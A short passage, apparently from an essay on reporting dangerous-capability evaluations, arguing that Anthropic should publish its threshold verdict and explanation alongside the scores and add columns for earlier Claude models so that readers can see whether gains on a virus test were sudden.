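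The table wouldn't guarantee calmer reporting. A journalist could pick the second row and truthfully write that Claude had passed a danger line on a virus test, which is more alarming than the verdict. This is a reason to publish the verdict and its explanation with the scores, rather than leave readers to choose a number.

A comparison of two models also can't show whether the improvement was sudden, because it gives only one gain on each test, with no earlier gains to compare it to. To show that, Anthropic would have to add a column for the model before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, graded with the same rubric, and keep adding columns after the verdict changed.
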